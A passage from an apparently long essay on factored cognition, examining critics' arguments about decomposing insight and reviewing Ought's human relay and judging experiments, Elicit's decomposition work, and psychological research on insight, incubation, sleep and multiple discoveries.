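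Wentworth did not think extra labour could fix everything, however, because someone who cannot tell real expertise from impressive fakery in a field probably cannot tell which other people can. One defender of HCH suggested sending the original question, unchanged, to many teams who would try different approaches and criticise each other's work. Wentworth replied that the person at the top would still have to know what to ask for, and that even the original question might not express what that person meant.

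### The argument as three premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth states the argument exactly like this, but their objections fit together as follows:

1. Some breakthroughs require a new way of representing the problem, and forming it takes longer than a bounded thinker's whole working life.
2. A thinker who has partly formed the new representation cannot write it down well enough for a successor to continue.
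3. A group cannot assemble the representation from parts that different thinkers have formed separately.

If all three premises are true, a group of bounded thinkers cannot reach these breakthroughs by reasoning that its members understand. A large enough tree could still reach them by searching blindly or by running a program that none of its members understands. The critics need all three premises. If the first is false, one worker can have the insight in a single sitting. If the second is false, a relay can develop it, and if the third is false, a tree can put it together.

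Evidence for the first premise has to cover the preparation as well as the moment of insight. One sentence in a paper convinced Wiles that he could finish his proof, but by then he had worked on it for years. The most useful cases would show whether a capable newcomer with the right reading material found the new idea within a day or a week. The answer could differ with the length of time, so a result for ten minutes is weak evidence about a month.

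To test the second premise, researchers could compare people who continue their own work with equally able newcomers who receive their notes. If the newcomers get just as far once they have caught up, the premise is false. A failure is harder to interpret. It supports the premise only if the cause was tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully write down. The notes may instead have been poor, or the newcomers may have had too little time to read them.

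Testing the third premise requires a group that reaches a new idea without anyone doing a very large share of the work. A team's discovery isn't enough by itself, because one member may have done most of the thinking. Wentworth made the same point when a commenter argued that companies achieve things individuals can't.

The history of Hessian-free optimization supports both sides. Researchers in mathematical optimization had studied the basic method for decades before Martens worked on it. In 1994 Pearlmutter found an efficient way to calculate exactly how a neural network's slope changes along a given direction, and in 2002 Schraudolph extended it while developing a different training method. Martens found that standard versions of Hessian-free optimization either failed to train neural networks or were far too slow, so he combined these earlier results with several changes of his own. He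 got the earlier parts in writing, from different people who had worked over many years. But he understood all the parts when he combined them, and everyone involved already knew calculus.

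## What happened when Ought tried it with people?

Christiano hoped to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment, and Ought set out to run such experiments with people. Until the autumn of 2018, Ought had only tried splitting questions informally, with one person playing every part. This was a weak test because someone who has read the main question still remembers it while answering the smaller ones. Over the next year and a half, Ought gave the parts to different people.

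### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay for Ought with volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and programming. The first player received a problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, that player left, and someone who had not seen any of the work took over. The chain ended when a player computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

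One of the simpler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. For 100 there are 190,569,291, so it is better to count them without listing them. If W(n, k) is the number of ways to make n from numbers no larger than k, then

W(n, k) = W(n, k − 1) + W(n − k, k)

because every sum either does without k or uses it at least once. The answer is W(100, 99), and a programmer who has seen the rule needs only a few lines of code. Even a small puzzle like this one has an idea to find and a program to write, and a relay can fail at either.

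The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The low success rate is weak evidence of failure because they spread their effort thinly. The average problem received 72 minutes, or about seven turns. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, and Ought had expected the relay to be much slower. Each newcomer also had to spend part of the 72 minutes reading.

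Most problems got less than the average amount of time. The longest chain had 41 players, who used up to 410 minutes, about a seventh of all the time spent. Fifteen of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes each. We can't learn much from those 15 about what a long relay could do.

Ought had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, so it concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient on problems of this kind. Players might have improved with practice. In an update at the end of 2018, Ought also noted that the volunteers varied greatly in skill and that some could not have solved these problems alone. This made it hard to tell whether a chain had failed because of the short turns or because of the players' lack of skill.

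### What the players left for each other

The 41-player chain worked on a problem called "Pandigital Step Numbers". In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress, but nobody corrected that line before the chain ended, and Ought thought the error had probably contributed to the failure. Each player had ten minutes to understand the problem, the notes and the code, which left little time to look for mistakes in someone else's program.

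Other chains went better. On "Prize Strings", the players built on one another's work and had the answer after three turns. On "A Scoop of Blancmange", the players reached an answer after 13 turns that was off by only 0.00000001, but the website still counted it as wrong.

The players helped their successors by putting labels in square brackets and crossing out dead ends, so that a newcomer could see which notes to skip. When the document for another problem became messy, some of them used their turns to tidy it and write down clear next steps. Ought found that people usually needed several turns to get used to working this way, because the natural impulse is to get as far as possible in ten minutes. The habits that seemed to help were restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for each part of the program, and keeping a list that showed which tasks were ready to start.

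One participant later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but had no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten-minute turn. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. In one problem about prime numbers, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the participant could do in a single turn without understanding the rest of the problem.

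Factored cognition worked here as its supporters hope, but it depended on an earlier player who understood the problem well enough to see that a fast test would help. The participant added that such tasks were not always available. Finding a bug, for example, often required understanding both the problem and the code.

### The story Wentworth heard

Wentworth gave a harsher account in his 2022 essay against splitting problems. He thought each turn lasted five minutes but wasn't sure. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people constantly repeated work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's write-up.

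In both accounts, documents became messy and newcomers struggled to catch up. But Ought said each turn lasted ten minutes, mentioned no lone player who solved problems from scratch, and published the "Prize Strings" chain as an example of people building on earlier work.

The dates don't fit either. Wentworth remembered Christiano telling him in the summer of 2019 about an upcoming Ought experiment, but this relay had ended in November 2018. He may have misremembered the year, or his informant may have played in a different relay, since Ought was running new ones with small teams by the end of 2018.

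Still, individual players could plausibly have solved some of the four problems alone. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah predicted that the relay would be very slow on harder problems. On easier ones, he thought, the fifth person might read the problem, work out the answer and ignore the first four. Any successes of that kind would be no evidence that a group can develop an idea together, but they would show that ten minutes can be enough for the right person to have one, at least on a puzzle of this size. Shah said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with somewhat harder problems.

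### Ninety seconds at a time

Ought's other program, Mosaic, was closer to HCH than the relay was. Each participant saw a single question in a workspace and could answer it or send smaller questions to other people.

Late in 2018, Ought held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds for each workspace.

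A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. If Ought meant elapsed time, the total labour was even greater, because several people were working at once. The sessions lasted an hour, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought that with more time they could have answered many or all of them.

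The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. That would be a different test, because a person who sees only 400 characters can still think about them for hours. It would bear more on Wentworth's objection than on Yudkowsky's.

To save time, Ought brought in people it called oracles, who had full background knowledge and no time limit. They answered the smaller questions that could obviously be split further, which left the other participants with the questions where this was in doubt. After seven sessions, Ought reported that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached its most difficult part.

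### From answering to judging

In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them judge other people's answers in pieces. It illustrated the difference with a question about the nouns in a sentence. Before the change, participants had to list the nouns, and afterward they had to say whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

One reason was that any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of work. Ought also saw no point in rebuilding an ability from fragments when experts or AI systems already had it, if people could check the results. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Judgments are also more useful for training an AI that cannot imitate people exactly, because they show which of two imperfect answers is better.

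The change also made the claim more modest because, as in debate, the short-lived workers now only had to check ideas, not find them.

Judging in pieces turned out to be hard too. In the new game, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it offered competing answers, one honest and the other trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question a new judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe. Nobody could lie about quotations from the review.

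One of these trees ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict, although 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 smaller questions. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed to follow only one branch of the tree. Ought said in 2019 that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

### Arguments about film reviews

In January 2020 Ought published a more controlled study. An expert, meaning someone who had read all of a Roger Ebert film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One such claim was that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims, each backed by quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

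Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. At least four judges assessed each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. It tested each tree at three depths. At depth 0 judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations. At depth 2 the tree had subclaims between the claim and the quotations, with about four steps in all.

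Ought used two settings to combine the judges' estimates. The first was whose estimate to use, from nearly the most sceptical judge (the 1st percentile) to the middle one (the 50th). The second was how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data, to maximise recall (the share of true claims that the method accepts) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80 per cent.

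With the best settings at depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, and ten of them were true. It missed the other 14 true claims. That gives a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of 0.69, since it was right about 34 of the 49. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Other settings did worse:

| Estimate used | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
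|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

An accuracy of 0.55 is no better than the judges achieved at depth 0, where they had no evidence and Ought had again fitted the settings afterwards. The best settings for depth 1 gave 0.65, and Ought could not tell whether the extra level of subclaims made a real difference. These figures may also overstate how well the method works, because the same expert chose the claim and built its tree, and was told to pick claims that a tree of this size could support. The study is modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it is very little evidence that they do this better with bigger trees.

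### Meaning that no quotation contains

Many of the mistakes came from splitting up the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers. Someone who read the whole review would have realized that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the clues were scattered across a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters in reply.

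Ought described the pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then in cases like this

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The judge who sees only q is right to find the claim likely, so more careful judging would not have helped. Judges also missed gaps in arguments. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because no quotation shows that something is missing.

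True claims failed for similar reasons. In one film review, a paragraph described a decent woman who suffers one small humiliation after another until she snaps. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but hardly any single sentence does. Ought examined 12 true claims that the method had rejected. For six of them, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures, so splitting the work was not always the only cause.

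Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help, but had tested neither. A larger tree could include a subclaim about the paragraph's tone, but somebody would still have to read the whole paragraph to think of it. In this study, an expert who had read everything came up with the subclaims.

### Letting each run read more

Ought had always meant to replace its participants with language models. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to break down questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. On new questions of this kind, the model's steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time. Ought then moved the work into Elicit, an AI assistant for people who read scientific papers. When someone asked in 2022 whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition, Ought's staff could name a few interested researchers at other organisations.

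The fullest account of this later work comes from Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*. A developer splits a task into steps for a language model, finds the step where it goes wrong, improves that step and tries again. This raised accuracy on three tasks:

- describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 25 to 65 per cent
- reporting how well participants kept to their treatment, from 53 to 70 per cent
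- answering questions about papers on language processing, from 38 to 69 per cent

The developer had the correct answers and did nearly all the splitting, so these figures aren't evidence that short-lived workers can divide a problem themselves. Splitting also wasn't always necessary. On the simpler question of whether a trial used a placebo, the finished system was right 98 per cent of the time, while a short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94 per cent of the time. The same program described the placebo correctly only 10 per cent of the time.

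Reppert and colleagues ran into the same difficulty as the film judges. Their original system picked one paragraph of a paper and answered from that, but the description of a placebo was often spread across several paragraphs. In the treatment task, every time the system missed information that was in the paper, it had picked a paragraph that did not contain it. They then ranked the paragraphs and gave the model several of them together, so the improvement came partly from giving a single run more of the text.

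Combining answers can also fail when every part is right. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues in which a language model got about 40 per cent of questions wrong despite having answered all their parts correctly. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning or asked itself follow-up questions. The models tested are now several generations old, so the figure may not hold for current systems.

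Reppert and colleagues also warned that without better tools, systems trained only on their final results would "eventually crush" systems built from visible steps.

By 2026 Elicit was no longer trying to isolate the workers, though it still let people inspect the steps. In August 2026 it launched a Research Agent, which plans and carries out research tasks. Elicit says it verifies the agent's process as well as its results, and that users can follow the reasoning as it happens. Projects keep sources, instructions and earlier results over long periods, so each session can build on the last. On Elicit's own test of drug-development decisions, the agent covered 76.7 per cent of the important considerations, against 68.8 per cent for Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.

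Later that month, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) introduced projects that whole teams can share, on the grounds that scientific progress is cumulative. Elicit sells research software and has no reason to keep its users or agents ignorant of the larger task, so we can't infer from its choices whether isolated workers could have managed. But because of those choices, Elicit's success doesn't count as a success for factored cognition in its strict form.

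### Who had the ideas?

None of these experiments measured conceptual insight. The reading tasks required understanding and judgment, but not a new way of representing a problem. The relay came closer, since every Project Euler problem requires some mathematical idea. But to learn about insight from the relay, we would need to know who first wrote down the idea that worked, how much of the earlier notes that player had used, and how long equally skilled people took to find the idea alone. Ought recorded the notes and code but had no comparison group.

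The details Ought published suggest that a lack of ideas was not always the problem. The "Pandigital Step Numbers" players had a large program with one wrong line, and the "Blancmange" players had an almost exact answer. Both chains seem to have found an approach but failed in carrying it out or checking it. The puzzles were also far too small to test the critics' claim that some ideas take months to form, because one person could solve them in an afternoon.

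Ought's own search for ways to divide questions is a better example of conceptual work. Ought had expected participants to find good strategies by playing the judging game and seeing who won. Participants invented some, but most depended on the game's particular rules or on the subject being music reviews. Ought decided that a few people needed to spend "concentrated time" on the problem instead of "intermittent time here and there", and gave the job to its staff.

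A critic would have predicted that, although it was a practical decision and not a controlled result. The participants remembered earlier games and could discuss them, so they were less limited than the workers in HCH. The staff found the problem difficult too, and the method they published the following January still worked only with carefully chosen settings.

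## How does an insight form in one person, and how long does it take?

Ought's relay left no record of who had each idea, or when. Psychologists have studied insight more closely, usually by giving one person a small puzzle that most people misread at first. They measure how long the person takes to solve it, how close the person feels to the solution before reaching it, and whether a break helps.

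### Turning a plus sign

Here is a false equation made of matchsticks, in Roman numerals:

III = III + III

You have to make it true by moving one stick, without throwing any away. The obvious thing to try is moving a stick from one number to another, but no such move works. Many solvers then reach an impasse, where they can't think of anything else to do. The answer is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side, which makes a second equals sign:

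III = III = III

*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) attributes the impasse to assumptions that people bring from school arithmetic. Solvers assume that they can't change a plus sign at will, and that an equation ought to describe a calculation. They can't solve this puzzle until they drop both assumptions. Psychologists use the term "restructuring" for such a change in how a solver represents a problem. Familiar symbols can also hinder solvers. You can correct XI = III + III by sliding one stick of the X to make a V, but people rarely think of an X as two sticks.

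Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each puzzle, and later met a second set of the same kinds:

| Example | Solution | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 seconds | 10 seconds |

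The 300 seconds is the time limit, which the experimenters also recorded as the time for anyone who failed. So about half the students or more had not thought of turning the plus sign when their time ran out. When they later saw IV = IV + IV, they typically needed ten seconds to solve it.

The experimenters had told the answer to everyone who failed, so the last column partly shows how easily people can pass on an insight. Many students took more than five minutes to find the answer, which can be explained in one sentence. This is encouraging for relays, but the critics' premise about notes concerns a new representation that is only partly formed, and these students received a complete one.

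The experiment gives less reason to expect that bringing in someone new would help. The students had learned their wrong assumptions at school, not while working on the puzzle, and a replacement would have learned them too. In HCH, the copies would all start with the same assumptions.

### Getting warmer

People sense that they are making progress on some problems but not on others. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) compared school algebra with puzzles such as how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. (The answer is to put one on a mound.) Every 15 seconds, students marked how close they felt to a solution on a line from cold to hot.

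The students' ratings rose gradually during the last minute before they solved an algebra problem, but on insight puzzles the ratings rose very little until they found the answer. The students also could not tell beforehand which insight puzzles they would solve. The correlation between their predicted order and their results was 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for the puzzles, which was no better than chance. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the puzzles and solved 34 per cent.

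Later experiments have given mixed results. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, again found that warmth rose more abruptly when people had an "Aha!" experience. But *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, in which people worked out how magic tricks were done, found no difference in warmth between solutions with and without a feeling of insight. Solvers may also make progress that they don't notice, which the ratings would not record.

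If the 1987 pattern holds for harder problems, a relay would be difficult to manage. A worker one step from the answer might leave the same discouraging note as one nowhere near it. A note reporting steady progress could even be a bad sign, because in an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people's feelings of warmth rose more gradually before wrong answers to insight problems than before right ones.

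The share of other students who solved a puzzle (correlation 0.77) predicted a student's success much better than the student's own feeling did. An organiser who had given a problem to many people would therefore know more about its difficulty than any one of them.

### Does a break help?

Incubation is a break from a problem after which a solution comes more easily. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies and found a positive effect. *Replication Unreliability in Psychology* (Tressoldi, 2012) gives its average size as 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who took a break would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if breaks made no difference.

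The benefit varied with the task and with the break:

- It was larger for tasks that ask for many different ideas, such as unusual uses for an object, than for insight puzzles made of words or pictures.
- It was larger when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break.
- It was smaller when people spent the break on something mentally demanding.
- For word puzzles that need insight, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did.

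Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a slightly larger average effect, 0.39, across 52 studies. They did not find that the difficulty of the task during the break mattered.

These averages come from small experiments, with an average of 31 participants per study in the 2009 review. Tressoldi calculated that a typical study had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of this size, so a single failure to find incubation is weak evidence against it. A positive average from many small studies isn't conclusive either, since Tressoldi's table also contains positive averages for extrasensory perception. Breaks probably help a little, but these figures give no reason to think that an insight puzzle becomes impossible without one.

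### Sleeping on it

Some of the most striking results come from sleep, which a worker who lives for only one day would have to do without. The usual test is the number reduction task. You see a string made up of the digits 1, 4 and 9, and combine the first two digits. If they are the same, you write that digit, and if they differ, you write the third one. You then combine your answer with the next digit in the string, and so on to the end. For the string 4 4 9 4 1 4 1 4, the answers are

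4, 1, 9, 4, 4, 9, 1

Only the last answer counts. Nobody tells the participants that it always matches the second answer, but anyone who notices this can stop after two steps.

The best-known result comes from *Sleep inspires insight* (Ullrich Wagner and colleagues, 2004). People practised a task with a hidden rule and came back eight hours later. Of those who had slept, 59 per cent found the rule, compared with 23 per cent of those who had stayed awake. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), a review that Wagner co-wrote, puts the usual rate without sleep at about 20 per cent.

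Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, added a 20-minute rest to the same task. Sixteen of the 103 participants found the rule before the rest. Among the others, 83 per cent of those who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, found the rule, though they had spent little more than a minute in N1. So did 31 per cent of those who stayed awake and 14 per cent of those who reached N2, the next stage.

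Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, set out to repeat this finding with another task. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to give away the answer, and nobody told them. The results pointed the other way:

| State during the rest | Found the rule, Lacaux and colleagues | Found the rule, Löwe and colleagues |
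|---|---|---|
| Awake | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 only | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Reached N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The difference in tasks may explain part of this, but some groups were very small. Both experiments also grouped participants by whether they fell asleep, so other differences between people who doze off easily and those who don't may have affected the result.

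Other attempts have also given weak or negative results. *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* used the number reduction task again, and four people (18 per cent) found the rule after a quiet night's sleep, while nobody did after a day awake. The difference is in the same direction as Wagner's, but one of this size could easily be chance. Löwe and colleagues also cite two 2018 papers, *Sleep does not promote solving classical insight problems and magic tricks* and *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving*, whose titles give their conclusions. At present there is no good reason to think that insight depends on sleep, or to say which stage of sleep would matter if it did.

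### Would a newcomer do as well?

Psychologists disagree about why breaks help, and their two main explanations have opposite consequences for short-lived thinkers. One is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. If so, replacing the thinker at the break loses that work. The other is that a break lets a wrong approach fade from memory. If so, a newcomer who never had that approach should do as well or better once they have caught up.

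Around 1990, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship found evidence in word-puzzle experiments that wrong ideas fade during a break. Breaks helped people after experimenters had given them misleading hints. Liu, Li and colleagues also found that such hints changed the effect of a break, and concluded that breaks loosen rigid thinking.

Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, argues that people work on a problem unconsciously during a break. His main evidence comes from experiments where the break begins as soon as people have read the problem. The break still helps, even though they have had no time to settle on a wrong approach, so forgetting one can't explain the benefit. In his own laboratory's studies, people listed unusual uses for objects, which is a weak test of restructuring because someone can think of new uses for a brick without first abandoning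 a mistaken view of it.

What people do during the break could also distinguish between the explanations. If the mind is working on the problem unconsciously, a demanding task should interfere. Sio and Ormerod found this pattern, but the newer meta-analysis did not. *Creativity*, a review of research on incubation, lists rest and chance reminders from the surroundings as other possible explanations. If rest explains the benefit, a rested newcomer would be at no disadvantage, but a chance reminder only helps someone who already has the problem in mind.

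Participants in Lacaux's experiment found the rule an average of 94 trials after the rest period, whether or not they had slept. If the sleeping mind had combined old experiences into a solution, Löwe and colleagues would expect people to know it on waking. They suggest that sleep may instead give people something like a "clean slate".

None of these experiments directly compares a rested solver with a newcomer who takes over the problem. The closest is an extra test in Wagner's study, in which people slept or stayed awake before first seeing the task. Sleep made no difference to their results. So the benefit of sleep in that study depended on earlier practice, which suggests that people need some experience of the problem as well as a fresh mind. However, the newcomers had no notes from anyone who had practised, so the test doesn't show whether notes could have replaced that experience.

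Comparing people who return to a puzzle after a break with newcomers would be unfair, because the returning people have all failed once, while the newcomers include some who would have solved it immediately. It would be fairer to compare one person who works for two sessions with two people who work for one session each. Metcalfe and Wiebe's students solved 34 per cent of their insight puzzles in up to four minutes. If two people each had that chance, independently, at least one would succeed 56 per cent of the time, so one person would need a 56 per cent success rate over two sessions to match them.

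Ten strangers would succeed 98 per cent of the time, although that figure is too high for a hard puzzle or for people who all share a wrong assumption.

### What puzzles leave out

Metcalfe and Wiebe followed an earlier suggestion that small puzzles could model scientific insight, and chose puzzles that needed as little work as possible apart from the insight itself. This made the experiment cleaner, but it removed the preparation, the part that critics of short-lived thinkers care about most.

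Knoblich and colleagues point out that an impasse on a matchstick puzzle is odd because anyone who eventually solves the puzzle had the necessary knowledge from the start. A researcher's impasse may be less mysterious, because some of the necessary facts or concepts may not exist yet. A break won't supply them, and neither will a newcomer, unless the newcomer happens to know something useful.

### Poincaré and the omnibus

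Knoblich and colleagues trace the sequence of exploring a problem, getting stuck, having an insight and carrying it out to the scientists Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré, who described their own work. In *Science and Method* (1908), Poincaré, a French mathematician, described discovering what he called Fuchsian functions, which repeat their values under a family of transformations.

Henri Poincaré spent 15 days trying to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist, working at his desk for an hour or two each day without success. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until some of them locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of the functions did exist. Later, on a geological excursion, he realised as he stepped onto an omnibus that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.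 He carried on with his conversation and checked the idea when he got home.

Poincaré knew that rest might explain such moments, but he thought unconscious work more likely. He pointed out that his inspirations came only after days of deliberate effort that had seemed useless. But either explanation would require this effort. It could give the unconscious mind something to work on, or give the conscious mind material to return to once a bad approach had faded.

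His account is weak evidence about timing. He was describing events of about 1880 nearly 30 years later, and he chose them because they made good examples. Nobody can check what he was thinking on the omnibus, or how close he had come to the idea the week before. He admitted that his feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, especially about ideas that came to him in bed while half asleep, which is close to the state that Lacaux and colleagues recommend.

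Even taken at face value, the story only partly supports the critics. The moments of insight were very short, and the preparation Poincaré describes for the first one took about two weeks, not years. But he was already a trained mathematician, and on the omnibus he connected geometry he knew with functions he had recently constructed himself, so someone who knew only the geometry could not have made the connection.

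### Darwin's notebooks

Charles Darwin left better evidence, because he wrote down his ideas as he had them. In July 1837 he began a notebook on how species change. In his autobiography, written almost 40 years later, he recalled that after 15 months of work he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population. It struck him at once, he wrote, that favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones would disappear.

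The psychologist Howard Gruber compared this memory with the notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974). He found a much more gradual process:

1. In the summer of 1837, Darwin supposed that simple living particles, which he called monads, kept arising from lifeless matter and developing into higher forms. He soon gave up the monads but kept the branching tree of descent that he had drawn while thinking about them.
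2. Over the next year he tried other explanations of how species adapt, including inherited habits and the direct effects of their surroundings. He already knew about the struggle for existence from Charles Lyell's work on geology.
3. On 28 September 1838 he wrote about Malthus's argument that populations grow faster than their food supply. He compared the pressure to a hundred thousand wedges forcing living things into the gaps in nature. The next day he was writing about the behaviour of monkeys, with no sign that he thought his search was over.
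4. About two months later he set out the theory in three short principles. Offspring resemble their ancestors, they vary slightly, and parents produce more of them than can survive.

Gruber concluded that Darwin's theory came from the growth of a whole system of ideas, including some he abandoned, and not from a single moment. Darwin's notebooks suggest that the restructuring took more than a year, although he was also busy with other work for much of that time. His autobiography alone would give the impression that it took an afternoon.

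This is fairly good evidence that preparation can matter more than the triggering idea. Malthus had published his essay 40 years before Darwin read it, and many capable people had read it without thinking of natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who later reached the theory independently, had also been thinking about the origin of species for years.

The preparation did not necessarily all have to happen in one head. Most of Darwin's notebook entries are short enough for someone to write in a day, and each records a small step: a fact, a question, or a reason to drop an idea. A supporter of factored cognition could see them as a relay in which the same man took every turn. But Darwin was writing for himself, and could fill in the gaps in his notes from memories of his reading and his five years on the *Beagle*. Gruber managed to follow the notes as a stranger, but he had the great advantage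 of knowing what Darwin would conclude.

In 1844 Darwin finished an essay of about 230 pages on his theory and wrote a letter to his wife, Emma, in case he died suddenly. He asked her to spend £400 on publishing it and to find a competent person to improve and enlarge it using his marked books and scraps of notes. He evidently believed that someone else could carry on from what he had written. But this was almost six years after he read Malthus, and that person would have received a complete argument to develop rather than a notebook full of false starts.

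## Would someone else have had the same idea?

Darwin never needed the successor he had asked Emma to find, but he had one in Alfred Russel Wallace, who in 1858 sent him an essay setting out natural selection. Wallace had worked out the idea without seeing Darwin's notes. Cases like this suggest that a discovery depends more on the state of knowledge than on any one mind. If so, a large enough crowd might make the discovery too.

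In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. According to *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's theory, he held that inventors get their materials and concepts from the existing culture, and that this makes their inventions inevitable. At least four people invented the electric streetcar in the 1880s, which nobody could have done during the last ice age.

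Another sociologist, Robert Merton, called such discoveries multiples, and those with only one discoverer singletons. In a 1961 paper he examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that the theory of multiples was also a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte and Engels, among others, had come upon it before Ogburn.

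Merton thought geniuses make a difference because, although others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, it would have taken many people to make them all. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. In about 400 of Kelvin's papers, Merton found at least 32 discoveries that 30 other people had also made between them. This suggests that many people of varying talent can replace one exceptional person. But Merton also took it as evident that imaginative ideas come from individuals rather than "the group".

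### Many attempts, each with a small chance

When several people independently make the same discovery, known as a multiple, it does not prove that the discovery was bound to happen. Merton warned that we usually know who succeeded but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Dean Simonton, a psychologist who studies creativity, showed that luck could produce much the same pattern as inevitability.

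Suppose that n people try to make a discovery, that each has a small chance p of succeeding, and that none of them affects the others. On average μ = np of them will succeed. The chance that exactly k of them succeed is close to

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution.

In this formula, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 pairs give a μ of about 0.85. With that value, 43 per cent of possible discoveries are made by nobody, 36 per cent by one person, and 21 per cent by two or more. So people could miss nearly half of the discoveries they might have made, even when multiples are common.

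Simonton summarizes his own papers in *Abstracts 1-199*. He reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in how many discoveries were made independently by two people, by three, and so on, in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He also compared three explanations using 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age and then individual genius.

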